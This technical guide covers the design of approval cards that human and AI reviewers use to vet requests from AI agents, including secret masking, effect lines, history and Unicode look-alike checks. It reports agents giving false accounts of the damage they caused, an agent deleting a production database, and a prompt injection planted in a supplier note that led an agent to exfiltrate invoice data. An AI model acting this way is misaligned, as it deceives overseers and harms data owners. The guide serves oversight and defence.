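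SafeHell's patterns for cleaning command output have a similar problem. One matches settings whose names end in `_URL`, `_TOKEN` or `_SECRET`, and suiflex acknowledges that a printout of a program's settings loses harmless values along with the secrets. On an approval card, redacting `_URL` values could hide which database a command connects to.

The gateway can search for the exact value of any secret it holds, which causes far fewer false alarms but can miss the secret if it's encoded. In *Filtered Sensitive Variables not masked in logs*, rwkarg found that the deployment tool Octopus masked a secret in its logs but not the same secret in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Searching for the secret's Base64 form isn't enough either, because that form depends on the text in front of the secret. The gateway should decode the text before searching it.

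When a pattern or entropy rule flags text, the card should hide only the flagged characters and label them "possible secret", since the rule may be wrong.

### What to put in the secret's place

Many programs print this:

```
Authorization: [REDACTED]
```

The line looks the same for a test token that can read one repository and an owner's token that can delete them all. A useful label gives the credential identity instead:

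```
Authorization  Bearer [token "github-deploy"]
  Owner        acme release team
  Permits      Read, write and delete all acme repositories
```

GitHub's audit log similarly records a hash of the token, the type of authentication and the token's permissions, but not the token itself (*About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*).

The label should keep the field's name and type. It can also include the length of a randomly generated token, which may help the reviewer notice that the agent copied only part of it. The card should leave out the length of a password that a person chose, because knowing it makes the password easier to guess. Empty values need no mask because they contain nothing to steal, and the reviewer needs to know if a request will leave an account without a password.

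Masking a secret should change only the card. For text that mixes secret and ordinary information, *How to show sensitive values*, another post by a Terraform user, proposes giving the program the real text and showing people a copy with only the secret parts replaced. In a gateway, the real text is the stored record.

A reviewer can also mistake a mask for part of the request. In their October 2026 study, Kodathala and colleagues used strings such as `<report placeholder>` in place of real messages and files in their test requests. They showed cards for these requests to 15 AI models acting as reviewers. The models refused harmless requests 103 times, and the placeholder was the stated reason for 88 of those refusals. In one case, the explanation was that the request "sends a placeholder rather than the requested report.txt". Without those 88 refusals, the false-denial rate would have been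 2% instead of 16%.

The models had a point, because the placeholder was the content the request would send. The study didn't test redaction and had no human reviewers, but a mask in the middle of an email could cause the same confusion. The reviewer might not know whether `[REDACTED]` is the gateway's label or a word the agent is about to send. A clearer label would be "[account number hidden on this card; the recipient gets the full number]". George went ahead without seeing the changes and the models refused, but both displays had left out what the reviewer needed to judge the request.

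### Partial display and fingerprints

Showing the first and last few characters of a token helps a reviewer find it in a list, and Nous Research's program displays its placeholder tokens this way by default. This is safe for a long random token, because dozens of characters remain unknown, but it reveals too much of a short password.

A hash also lets people compare secrets without seeing them, since equal values produce equal hashes. But anyone can compute an ordinary hash such as SHA-256, so an attacker can hash every likely value and look for a match, which takes at most 10,000 tries for a four-digit PIN.

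Showing part of a secret alongside its hash makes the rest easier to recover. If a record shows the first six and last four digits of a typical 16-digit payment card number, the six hidden digits have a million possible combinations. The last digit is a checksum that rules out nine in ten of them, so an attacker has to hash only 100,000 numbers, which takes a laptop less than a second. PCI SSC, the card industry's security standards body, says in *How can an entity ensure that hashed and truncated versions cannot be correlated?* (2025) that the simplest solution is not to store both. Since 31 March 2025, the industry's rules have also required a secret key for any hash that makes card numbers unreadable, according to PCI SSC's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply to previously hashed PANs?* (2023).

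HMAC is the standard way to add a key. It computes a fingerprint from the value and a secret key together, so an attacker without the key can't test guesses. Vault's audit log uses HMAC-SHA256, and an authorised person who already has a value can ask Vault for its fingerprint and search the log for it. A gateway that offers this lookup has to restrict it, because an attacker could also use it to test guesses. The gateway also has to keep the same key for as long as it needs to compare fingerprints. Turning a Vault audit log off and on again creates a new salt, so nobody can compare values with the old entries after that.

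Reviewers shouldn't have to compare fingerprints by eye, because the gateway can compare them and write the result in words. If a request sets a new production password, a note such as "same password as the staging account" would be a good reason to deny it.

The digest that ties an approval to a request can reveal a short secret. If a request sets a four-digit PIN, and the card shows the digest and every other field in the record, anyone who has the card can rebuild the record with each possible PIN until the digest matches. To prevent this, the gateway should add a long random value to the stored record and keep that value off the card. SafeHell's log has a similar weakness, because it stores a SHA-256 hash of each command, and a command may contain a short password. GitHub's unkeyed hashes of tokens are safer because the tokens are long and random.

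### Signed tokens

Some tokens contain a readable description of what they permit. A JSON Web Token (JWT) usually has three parts separated by dots: a header, a set of claims and a signature. The first two are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who has the token can read them. The signature shows that the issuer wrote the claims. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, requires servers to check the signature, so without it the token is useless on any server that follows the standard. The gateway can therefore drop the signature and still show the claims. With the claims from Bertocci's example, the card would look like this:

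```
Authorization  Bearer [signed token, signature removed]
  Issued by    https://authorization-server.example.com/
  Account      5ba552d67
  Valid for    https://rs.example.com/
  Permits      openid profile reademail
  Expires      15 December 2021, 00:41 UTC
```

Cloudflare used this method in the HAR sanitizer it released after the Okta attack. By default, the sanitizer removes all session cookies and JWTs. But support staff need the JWT to investigate faults in Access, Cloudflare's login product, so the sanitizer can remove just the signature from those tokens. Johnson calls this "just enough" sanitization and says no single rule fits every kind of data. Okta's upload filter also removes signatures and leaves all claims.

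The claims may include personal data, such as a person's name, email address and group memberships. Okta doesn't try to remove user information and recommends recording the session with a test account. An approval card has to describe the real account, so it should show only the claims that affect the decision: the issuer, account, destination, permissions, roles and expiry. Showing these claims in separate rows is also safer than showing the token with its signature removed, because a badly built server might accept the unsigned token.

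The gateway should check the signature before removing it, because anyone can write false claims into an unsigned token. It also can't depend on claims alone, because the issuer may change the token format at any time. Bertocci forbids client programs from reading access tokens for this reason.

### A request that sets a new password or key

Suppose an agent at acme wants to change the password of `billing-admin`, an account on the production database. The reviewer needs to know which account will change, what still uses the old password, and who will know the new one, but doesn't need to see the new password itself.

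Tools that compare Kubernetes settings already separate the change from the value. In a copy of the source code for `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, published by NetApp, the masks for a changed secret are `*** (before)` and `*** (after)`. diffyml's *Sensitive Value Masking* describes a tool that hides the contents of a new or deleted secret but leaves its type and descriptive details visible for review. A card can add the consequences:

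```
EFFECT     Replaces the password of a production account
TARGET     billing-admin on db-prod-3.acme.example
password   [current value] -> [new value]
CHOSEN BY  The agent; the model provider's logs may contain it
USED BY    3 services, which will lose access until someone
           updates them
```

The fourth line is a reason to deny this request even if the change is sensible. The agent can then resubmit the request with a placeholder for a new password, which the gateway generates, stores and never shows to the agent.

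When a request adds an SSH public key to an account, the card should show the key and its owner, or "owner unknown". The public key isn't secret, and whoever holds the matching private key will be able to log in. A rule that masks every field named `key` would hide who is about to get access.

### An upload that contains secrets

An agent wants to send `debug.log` to an outside company's support site, and line 212 of the file contains a GitHub token. If the gateway masks the token only on the card, the log looks clean, so the reviewer misses the best reason to deny the request and approves it. The gateway then sends the original file, and the token leaves acme.

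The card therefore has to report the secret as part of the effect:

```
EFFECT     Sends a file and 1 secret to a company outside acme
FILE       debug.log, 48 KB
SECRET     Line 212: token "github-deploy"
           Permits: read, write and delete all acme repositories
POSSIBLE   Line 340: may be a password
```

GitHub's *About bypass requests for push protection* explains that a contributor without special permission must ask designated reviewers before pushing a commit that contains a secret. Cloudflare's *HAR file detection and sanitization* (2026) describes a filter that either blocks uploads of uncleaned HAR files or redirects the user to the sanitizer.

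A gateway should likewise refuse an upload that contains a known secret and tell the agent to remove the secret, unless the operator has listed the destination as allowed to receive secrets, such as acme's own password store. Uploading the cleaned file is a new request and gets a new card. If the gateway removed the secret itself after approval, the request it sent would no longer match the approved digest.

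### Secrets inside an SSH command

The card has to show the exact command string, including its quotation marks, so a mask can replace only the secret's own characters. Suppose the agent sends this command:

```
mysql --user=admin --password='blue horse 7' -e 'DROP TABLE old_orders' shop
```

The card should show:

```
mysql --user=admin --password='[hidden: admin password]' -e 'DROP TABLE old_orders' shop
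```

If the agent had left out the quotation marks, the server would take only `blue` as the password. A mask that also covered the quotation marks would make the correct and faulty commands look the same.

The gateway should split the command into words before masking secrets, and keep each mask within one word. A mask that ran to the end of the line could hide an instruction such as `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table. A mask should also never cover a shell operator, a variable or an inner command. If the secret contains any character that the shell would treat as special, the gateway should refuse the command, because the hidden text could do more than supply a password.

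It is better to keep secrets out of commands altogether. *Credentials & Connections* warns that a secret typed as a command option appears in the list of running processes, where other users of the machine may see it. On Linux, `chpasswd` reads an account name and a new password from standard input instead. The command is then only `sudo chpasswd`, and the card can show the input as `deploy:[new password, generated by the gateway]`.

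### Letting a reviewer see a hidden value

A reviewer sometimes needs to see a masked value, for example when a "possible secret" may be the ID of the commit to deploy. The Slack message should link to the gateway's own page, where an authorised reviewer logs in and opens that one field. The value should not be posted back to the chat. GitHub similarly emails reviewers a link to the request rather than the secret itself.

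Some tools only have a switch that turns masking off. Kubernetes' *kubectl diff* lists a `--show-secrets` option that stops masking secret values in the output. HashiCorp's *Check the value of sensitive attributes in terraform plan* suggests a function that makes a sensitive value readable in the plan. Everyone who can read that plan can then see the value, including people with no part in the decision.

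The gateway should log who opened which field, when, and for which request, but not the field's value. As with approval decisions, it should save the entry before showing the field, and keep the field hidden if the save fails. Vault similarly doesn't respond to requests when none of its enabled audit logs can record them.

Reviewers don't need a way to reveal credentials that the gateway holds. They can judge a request by which credential it uses, and showing the secret value would only add a risk of theft. Permit.io's gateway has no interface that returns a stored secret, even to an administrator.

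The operator can also use the log to find masks that hide too much. If reviewers keep opening the same field and finding an order number, the operator should stop masking that field.

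## Why vague descriptions fail, and what to write in their place

A card can show every field of a request and still mislead the reviewer, who reads the description at the top first. If the description looks harmless, such as "Update server settings", a reviewer with 90 seconds may not read the rest.

### Three ways a description fails

A description can leave out the field that matters. "Update server settings" fits both a request that changes how long a server keeps its logs and one that opens the customer database to the internet. The two requests differ in which settings they change and the new values, and the description includes neither.

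A vague description can also give the purpose of a request instead of its effect. An agent fixing a login error might restart the login service, delete every user's session or turn off the password check, and "Fix the login error" accurately describes all three. Stated purposes are nearly always good, so a reviewer who reads only the purpose ends up judging the goal instead of the action the agent would take.

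Finally, if the agent writes the description, it may get it wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database seems to have believed it was working in staging, so even an honest description would have been false. Agents aren't much more reliable after they've done damage. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents damaging files. In the reports that include the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

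All three faults give the reviewer no reason to refuse, as the two shorter PocketOS cards did. A reviewer needs to find something that conflicts with what they know or want, such as the wrong server or an extra recipient, to refuse for a good reason. If the card leaves out the details that would show such a conflict, approving is the sensible response and the card's designer is at fault.

Zhong and colleagues count 80 file-damage reports in which the user had switched to automatic approval, some of which overlap with the 31 that involved uninformative prompts. They conclude that frequent prompts with little information push people to allow everything. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully recover.

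### What people approved with four kinds of card

The best human evidence comes from a November 2026 experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In it, 80 volunteers reviewed requests from an agent that handled email, shared documents and purchasing. Each person used one of four interfaces and decided on 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

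The simplest interface showed only a short description of the action. The next added the call's exact arguments. Another added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The last contained the same facts as the log version, but put the instructions first, highlighted the steps that mattered and stated their combined consequence in one place.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time |
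|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

From the first row to the last, the catch rate rose from 45.0% to 75.8%, while the false-denial rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts lowered harmful approvals by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjustment for differences such as the type of task. The 95% interval for that step runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so it includes no effect. A builder can be fairly confident that putting the facts on the card helps, but the benefit of organising them is likely but unproven.

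The study has other limits. Only 20 people used each interface, all unpaid volunteers from social media, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Half the requests were harmful, whereas a working reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests in a row and stop expecting harmful ones. None of the tasks involved raw HTTP or SSH requests. Even under these conditions, people with the best interface approved about one in four harmful requests, so a card shouldn't be the only protection for anything irreplaceable.

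A survey of developers gives weaker support for showing concrete facts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the 203 users of coding agents surveyed said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully review most of the agent's code were not significantly more careful about approvals. But those who inspect diffs, which list the changed lines of a file, were less casual about approving four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though cautious people may simply read more diffs.

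### What model reviewers caught

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 AI models as reviewers. Each model judged the same requests twice, once from the agent's description and once from a card that the gateway rendered from the call. The models caught 30% of the requests that had something wrong in them from the description and 98% from the card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest caught 90% with it.

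In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description gave the boss's address and the subject, both correct, and all 15 models approved, one of them because the action matched the user's request "exactly". All 15 refused when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

Models caught 96% of requests to a lookalike host name even from the agent's description, because the agent had repeated the suspicious name in it. Requests with a wrong but plausible value were the hardest to catch from the card, at 88%. Reviewers need something to compare such a value with, so a card for a changed payee or server should also show the previous one. Models wrongly denied requests only when reviewing the card, mostly because of placeholder text in the test requests.

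Kodathala and colleagues state that these results are not evidence about human reviewers. A model processes the whole card every time, but a tired person may read only the top line. The test shows that the card contained enough information for a good decision, but a builder still has to find out whether human reviewers use it.

### Writing the effect line

The effect line replaces the vague description at the top of the card. The gateway builds it from five parts:

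| Part | What it states | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | What the request does | The HTTP method and path, the GraphQL field, or the program and its options |
| Object | The thing affected, by kind and name | The identifier in the request, with a lookup |
| Target | The system and environment, or the recipient | The destination and the operator's inventory |
| Quantity | How many items or people, or how much money | The request, or a read-only count |
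| Reversibility | Whether the operator can undo it, how, and until when | The operator's dated notes on the service |

The verb should come from a short list of words with plain meanings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of people without a software background, organises permissions around everyday consequences such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. For HTTP and SSH, the list also needs "creates", "changes", "replaces", "runs" and "gives access to". "Update", "manage", "sync" and "process" are too broad. If a request changes a setting, the card should show the old and new values, as in "Changes the log retention from 90 days to 7". If a request does several things, the card should list the most serious first.

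Reversibility belongs in the line because people base decisions on it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports, from interviews and a survey, that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. A claim that an action can be undone has to be true, because the claim alone can raise approvals. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) showed 960 people differently worded requests for phone permissions. A reminder that they could change their choice later raised the odds of approval by 28%. If the operator hasn't recorded whether an action can be undone, the line should end with "Undo: not known".

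The operator writes a sentence template for each operation. For GitHub's `DELETE /repos/{owner}/{repo}`, the template might begin "Deletes the repository {owner}/{repo}". The gateway fills it in from the request and its own lookups, never from the agent's explanation. Writing these templates takes time, so it makes sense to start with the destructive operations that each production credential allows.

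An AI-written summary, which Deno's gateway offers as an option, needs less preparation. But the model would read text the agent wrote, such as a message body, and could repeat a false statement or follow an instruction in it. If an operator wants one, it should appear further down the card with its own label.

An effect line can also be wrong, for example because the operator's sentence is out of date. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on a confident summary, and they propose a further study with deliberately wrong summaries. The card therefore has to keep showing the fields behind the line so that a reviewer can check them. The line should also describe the effect without a verdict such as "safe", since the gateway has no information about what the user wanted.

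### Four descriptions rewritten

The services, numbers and names in these examples are invented. In the first, an agent changes a firewall, which controls who can connect to a server:

```
VAGUE     Update server settings
REQUEST   PUT https://api.cloud.example/v1/firewalls/fw-19
          {"rules":[{"port":5432,"from":"0.0.0.0/0"}]}
EFFECT    Opens the production customer database to the whole
          internet and removes 3 existing firewall rules.
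          Restoring the rules closes it again, but cannot
          recover data that someone has already copied.
```

The range `0.0.0.0/0` covers every ordinary internet address. The operator's inventory links `fw-19` and port 5432 to the customer database. The gateway counts the removed rules by comparing the request with the current list.

The next description is accurate about the purpose and leaves out the quantity:

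```
VAGUE     Notify customers about maintenance
REQUEST   POST https://api.mail.example/v1/campaigns/812/send
          {"list":"all-contacts"}
EFFECT    Sends the email "Maintenance on Sunday" to 48,210
          people outside acme, immediately. No recall.
```

The gateway queries the mail service for the size of the list. If acme has about 3,000 customers, the list's size alone is a reason to deny the request.

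For an SSH command, the effect often depends on what a program does with one word:

```
VAGUE     Fix the login error
COMMAND   redis-cli -n 2 FLUSHDB
EFFECT    Deletes all 61,400 login sessions from the production
          session server. Every user has to log in again.
          No backup.
```

`redis-cli` controls Redis, a program that stores data in memory, and `FLUSHDB` empties the selected database. The gateway can count the entries with the harmless command `DBSIZE`, and the inventory records that database 2 holds login sessions. Running `FLUSHDB` may well fix the error, but a reviewer who sees the effect line can ask the agent to wait until night, when few people are logged in.

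The last example deletes files by age:

```
VAGUE     Clean up old logs
COMMAND   sudo find /var/log/app -type f -mtime +7 -delete
EFFECT    Deletes 312 files (18 GB) from the production payment
          server, including 41 in the folder "audit".
          No backup. Counted at 14:02.
```

The gateway gets the list of files to be deleted by running the same search without `-delete`. It should do this only with commands it can parse completely, because removing `-delete` from a more complicated command might not make it safe to run. The description "old logs" can make audit records sound disposable, even though a company may have to keep them for years.

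### When the gateway can't tell what a request will do

Some effects depend on code or data outside the request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and recompile a program. The command deletes only the build files in one project folder, but deletes the source code and its history in another. Each project defines `clean` in its own instructions, so no template for `make` can distinguish the two cases.

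Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container that it can restore, with the network off, and gives a model reviewer a report of what changed. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0%. Harm remained low in both versions, occurring in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks with predictions and 7.8% with observations. Prediction therefore caught the danger mainly by making the reviewer suspicious of harmless commands too. Human reviewers with a queue of requests might not tolerate that for long.

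If a gateway can copy everything a command will touch, it can run the command on the copy first and list the changes on the card. This works well for database migrations. In one of Caper's tests, `make migrate` shrank a database from 32 KB to 20 KB because it also dropped three tables. A card could show that loss before anyone ran the command on the real database. A trial run can't safely reveal the result of a payment or an email. The program may also behave differently the second time, so the card should read "In a trial run on a copy", followed by the changes.

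If no trial is possible, the effect line should state what the gateway knows and what it doesn't:

```
EFFECT    NOT KNOWN. Runs /opt/release.sh, which the gateway
          cannot read, as root on a production server.
```

The agent's explanation must not fill this gap. If the gateway refuses the request, it should tell the agent what is missing so the agent can send the script's text or split the work into simpler requests.

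Refusing everything unknown blocks some harmless work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that reports "unknown" separately from "violation". When it received only part of the agent's records and blocked every unknown, agents completed 76.7% of harmless tasks. They suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That is reasonable for a restart in staging, where a mistake does little harm, but not for a script with full control of the payment server.

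### What to do with the agent's explanation

The agent's explanation can include the purpose of the request, which the request itself can't contain. It can also expose a mistake, as on the full PocketOS card, where the explanation mentioned staging but the target was in production.

The danger is that some reviewers will decide on the explanation alone. The closest evidence from people comes from studies of phone apps, which can explain why they want access to the camera or location, and the findings conflict. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded the decisions of 1,719 Android users on their own phones. They denied 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% with one. The researchers did not assign the explanations, so the apps that gave them may have differed in other ways.

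Experiments can test the effect of wording separately from the effect of the app. In the test by Elbitar and colleagues, a specific reason made people feel better informed than a vague one but didn't significantly change how often they approved. An unproven promise not to collect personal data raised the odds of approval by 43%. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, found no detectable effect of reasons on whether 2,579 Android users chose to share their location. Only 32% could identify the last reason they had seen, so many had probably not read it. Berke and Johnson also describe a 2014 experiment in which giving a reason raised approvals regardless of what it said.

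Explanations seem to sway some people who read them, and their quality seems to matter less than it should. Reassurance seems to be the most persuasive part of an explanation and the least useful for a decision. But phone users see the same few permissions repeatedly, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for someone reviewing production requests.

A builder can remove the agent's explanation, collapse it until the reviewer opens it, or leave it visible with a warning label. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who always believes the agent. When the card included a labelled explanation, this reviewer approved bad requests with false descriptions 54% of the time, the same rate as with no trusted card. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%. Removing it made little difference to the real models, changing at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of them. The simulation shows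 what would happen if a reviewer ignored the label, but it doesn't measure how many people would ignore it.

Of these choices, only removing the explanation protects such a reviewer, but people who need to know the purpose may then ask the agent in the chat, where its explanation appears without any facts beside it. A label alone is easy to add but depends entirely on the reviewer's discipline. Collapsing the explanation is a compromise, since the reviewer sees the effect first and can still open the explanation to check whether the two conflict. None of these studies measured whether collapsing changes human decisions.

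Most cards should collapse the agent's explanation under a label such as "Written by the agent, not checked". If a request can't be undone and the gateway can show its purpose from a better source, the gateway should leave the explanation out. The best source is the user's original instruction, word for word, provided the gateway receives it from the user and not through the agent.

### When the card has to include earlier steps

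Even an accurate effect line can omit the reason to refuse, which may lie in an earlier step. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so a card for this step alone would give no reason to deny it.

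The card needs to show the history when an earlier step changes what the request means. This happens when the request sends or publishes something the agent assembled earlier, or runs a script the agent wrote. It also happens when the request adds to a series, such as a fifth small payment to the same account, where the total matters more than the latest amount. A request to restart a server usually needs no history, and a full log would only give the reviewer more to read.

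Hossain and colleagues track where each file came from by recording every step and letting each new file inherit the origins of everything that went into it. A file made from the invoice table counts as containing invoice data even if the agent copied only the totals. This rule causes some unnecessary warnings, but it doesn't lose track of sensitive data. Their monitor detected 107 of 120 forbidden actions and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless ones. When it could block actions, test runs with a forbidden result fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. If the operator has written down that raw invoices must not leave the company, the gateway can therefore refuse many of these requests without asking anyone.

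For the rest, the card should put the user's limit next to the steps that bear on it:

```
EFFECT       Sends report.csv to the external auditor.
             The file contains 1,840 raw invoice rows. No recall.
USER'S LIMIT "summary totals only"
HISTORY      14:02  Read the invoices from the accounts system
             14:05  Copied the raw rows into report.csv
             14:09  Asks to send report.csv (this request)
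```

The history should list each step that the request depends on. In the user study, the organised interface did no better than the plain log on requests whose danger came from a dependency across several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 with each. The sample is small, but Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may be too short for such cases and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

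A gateway for HTTP and SSH records the invoices arriving and the file leaving, but not what the agent did with them on its own machine. It can still search the file for rows it delivered earlier, and a match is strong evidence that the data came from those rows. Failing to find a match proves little, since the agent may have reformatted or compressed the data. In that case, the card should read "Origin not known. The agent read 1,840 invoice rows 7 minutes ago", and the reviewer can open the file before deciding.

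## Layout, hidden characters and the decision buttons

The card has to put the decisive facts first, and the text on the screen has to match what the gateway will send. Otherwise, a reviewer can miss a fact that is below the edge of a phone screen or mistake one character for another that looks the same, even if the card contains everything they need.

### The order of the card

The card should start with the effect line, followed by the target and its environment, the credential identity, the exact request, any warnings, and finally the agent's explanation. With this order, someone who reads only the first screen learns what will happen, to what, and on whose authority. The warnings follow the request because most of them refer to one of its fields, but their count should appear directly under the effect line so the reviewer sees it before scrolling.

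There is little evidence for this exact order. Hossain and colleagues tested an organised interface that also put the consequence in one prominent place, but it changed several things at once.

Suppose prod-codex asks to email a list of suppliers. On a phone, the card could look like this, with square brackets around the buttons:

```
ACME APPROVALS
No answer by 14:12 counts as denial

EFFECT
Sends the email "Supplier list, March"
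to 3 people, 1 of them outside acme.
No recall.
2 WARNINGS (below the request)

TARGET
Production mail service
to    ana.ruiz@acme.example
to    tom.berg@acme.example
bcc   k.lind@north-audit.example
      OUTSIDE ACME

CREDENTIAL
mail-finance
Owner     acme finance team
Works in  Production
Purpose   Send supplier notices
Permits   Send mail as the finance team

REQUEST
POST https://api.mail.example
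/v1/messages
(no query parameters)
to        2 addresses, listed above
bcc       1 address, listed above
subject   "Supplier list, March"
body      "Hi all, here is the supplier
          list for March."
          44 of 2,140 characters shown
          2,096 HIDDEN     [Read all]

WARNINGS
1  First email from this credential to
   k.lind@north-audit.example
2  12 invisible characters in the body

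AGENT  prod-codex
[Show the agent's explanation]
Written by the agent, not checked

[Deny]      [Deny with a reason]
[Ask for more detail]

[Approve once]
Read all 2,140 characters first
```

"Approve once" stays inactive until the reviewer has opened the full email, while "Deny" works immediately.

On a wide screen, the request can move into a second column beside the effect line, target and credential. More of the email also fits before the gateway has to shorten it. The facts and labels should stay the same, so a reviewer who knows the card from a laptop can find the same lines on a phone.

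A chat message has less room. It should contain the effect line, every target, the credential and the number of warnings, with a link to the full card. If the whole request doesn't fit, the message can have a "Deny" button but shouldn't have an approval button. Deno's default of only linking to the dashboard is therefore safer than TAP's Telegram message, which has an approval button under a preview of the body.

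### Shortening long content

The gateway should never cut text silently. Three dots at the end of a line aren't enough, because they could be part of the text and don't show whether 10 characters are missing or 10,000. The gateway should add a note, outside the quotation marks around the agent's text, that gives the amount of text shown and the amount hidden.

When a request is too long to show in full, the gateway should show the material fields first, wherever they are in the request, and shorten the rest. If it kept only the beginning of a 300-line settings file, the reviewer might not see that line 280 gives someone administrator access.

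Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, advice from the project behind the Chrome browser, recommends shortening a long host name from the front and always keeping the registrable domain, such as `north-audit.example`. This matters mainly for notification titles, where the name can't continue on a second line. Chromium also advises leaving out the path and query when someone has to make a security decision, because a website's owner can put misleading text there. An approval card still needs to show the path, since it often determines what the request does, but can put it on a separate line from the host.

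The card has to list every recipient, host and path that the request affects. A reviewer checks a list by looking for an entry that doesn't belong, and "ana.ruiz and 2 others" may hide that entry. Similarly, if a command deletes four temporary directories and one that holds customer files, a shortened list may hide the customer directory. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who reads the main fields and sometimes misses a difference. With a card that showed only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks got through, compared with 6% for the full card. These percentages depend on assumed error rates, but the shorter card did worse because it left out the extra recipient or the changed text.

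If a request has too many recipients to fit on a phone screen, such as four hundred, the card should give the total, list everyone who is outside the company or hasn't been contacted with this credential before, and put the complete list behind a button.

If the hidden part could change the decision, the reviewer should have to open it before approving. The gateway can waive this when it has checked the content another way, for example by matching a file to a reviewed release. Otherwise, it should require the reviewer to open hidden text in any request that can't be undone. Opening the text doesn't prove that anyone read it, but without this step a reviewer can approve something they had no chance to read.

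### Characters that don't display as they act

The server receives characters as numbers assigned by Unicode, the worldwide standard for text, while the reviewer sees only their shapes. Some characters are invisible, some change the display order of the text around them, and some look identical to others. Most of these characters have a legitimate use, so the gateway can't refuse every request that contains one.

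Some languages, such as Persian, need invisible characters to spell some words correctly. The Unicode Consortium, in its standard on displaying program code, recommends an option that shows invisible characters while preserving their effect on the surrounding text. An approval card should be stricter with host names, paths, identifiers and commands, where these characters rarely belong. It should replace each one in those fields with a visible code, and a long run with a marker such as "[400 blank characters]". In the text of an email, it can display the characters normally, count them in a warning, and mark their positions in the full view.

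Right-to-left scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew, and Unicode control characters that switch text direction, can rearrange text on the screen without changing what the server receives. The Unicode Consortium recommends laying out program code piece by piece, so that one piece can't reorder the next. The card needs to lay out each label and value separately for the same reason. If a command contains a direction control, the card should show the control's standard abbreviation in its place.

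The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to detect names that look alike. A program drops the invisible characters from a name and replaces each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group. The result is called a skeleton, and two names with the same skeleton are easy to confuse. The gateway can compare the requested host's skeleton with that of every host in the operator's inventory. If the skeletons match but the names differ, the card should show a warning such as "Looks like api.github.com, but is a different host".

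Simpler checks work badly. A check for mixed alphabets misses a name written entirely in one non-Latin alphabet, such as the Consortium's example of "scope" in Cyrillic letters. Flagging every letter that resembles an English one causes too many false alarms for people who write in other alphabets. With the skeleton method, the gateway has to recompute stored skeletons after a Unicode update, because the look-alike data changes between versions. The method also can't catch a misleading name made of ordinary letters, such as `google-update.com`, one of Chromium's examples, so the operator's list of permitted hosts has to block it.

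When the card appears in a terminal, some characters can move the cursor, erase text or change colours, so a tool like SafeHell has to escape all of them before printing a command. Chat services turn certain punctuation into bold text, mentions or links, and a link's text can differ from its address. The gateway should send the agent's values as plain text where the service allows it, and otherwise escape the markup.

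A fixed-width typeface that clearly distinguishes 0 from O and 1 from l makes host names and commands easier to read correctly. According to Chromium, a character missing from the typeface may appear as a blank, so the gateway should display a code for any character it can't draw.

The agent's text also must not look like the gateway's. Chromium gives the example of a padlock symbol in an address, which people may take as the browser's confirmation that the site is secure. The gateway's labels and warnings should have a fixed position and style that no value from the request can use. The markers for hidden characters need this too, because a command could contain the words "[400 blank characters]" as ordinary text. TAP applies the same principle to its notifications. An organisation can add its name, colour and logo only through the dashboard, never through a request.

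### Six rules from ASU

ASU, Kodathala and colleagues' reference design, has six rules for its card:

1. It puts values in quotation marks and shows their types, so that different requests always produce different cards.
2. It escapes and flags unusual characters, replaces runs of blanks with a counted marker, and caps long values with a warning and a button to expand them.
3. It lists argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section, each with the prefix `arg.`, and never uses them as its own labels.
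4. It treats every recipient, account, URL and path as a target, names all of them in the title, and checks whether each recipient is new.
5. It flags any command that passes inline code to an interpreter.
6. It collapses the agent's explanation and labels it as untrusted.

These rules are a good minimum, although a title listing 400 recipients would be useless. The 15 model reviewers caught all of the requests with padded text when they read ASU's card, but none when they read the agent's description. The padding had disappeared from the description, so this result mainly supports showing the real value. The study didn't test whether people notice a marker for hidden characters.

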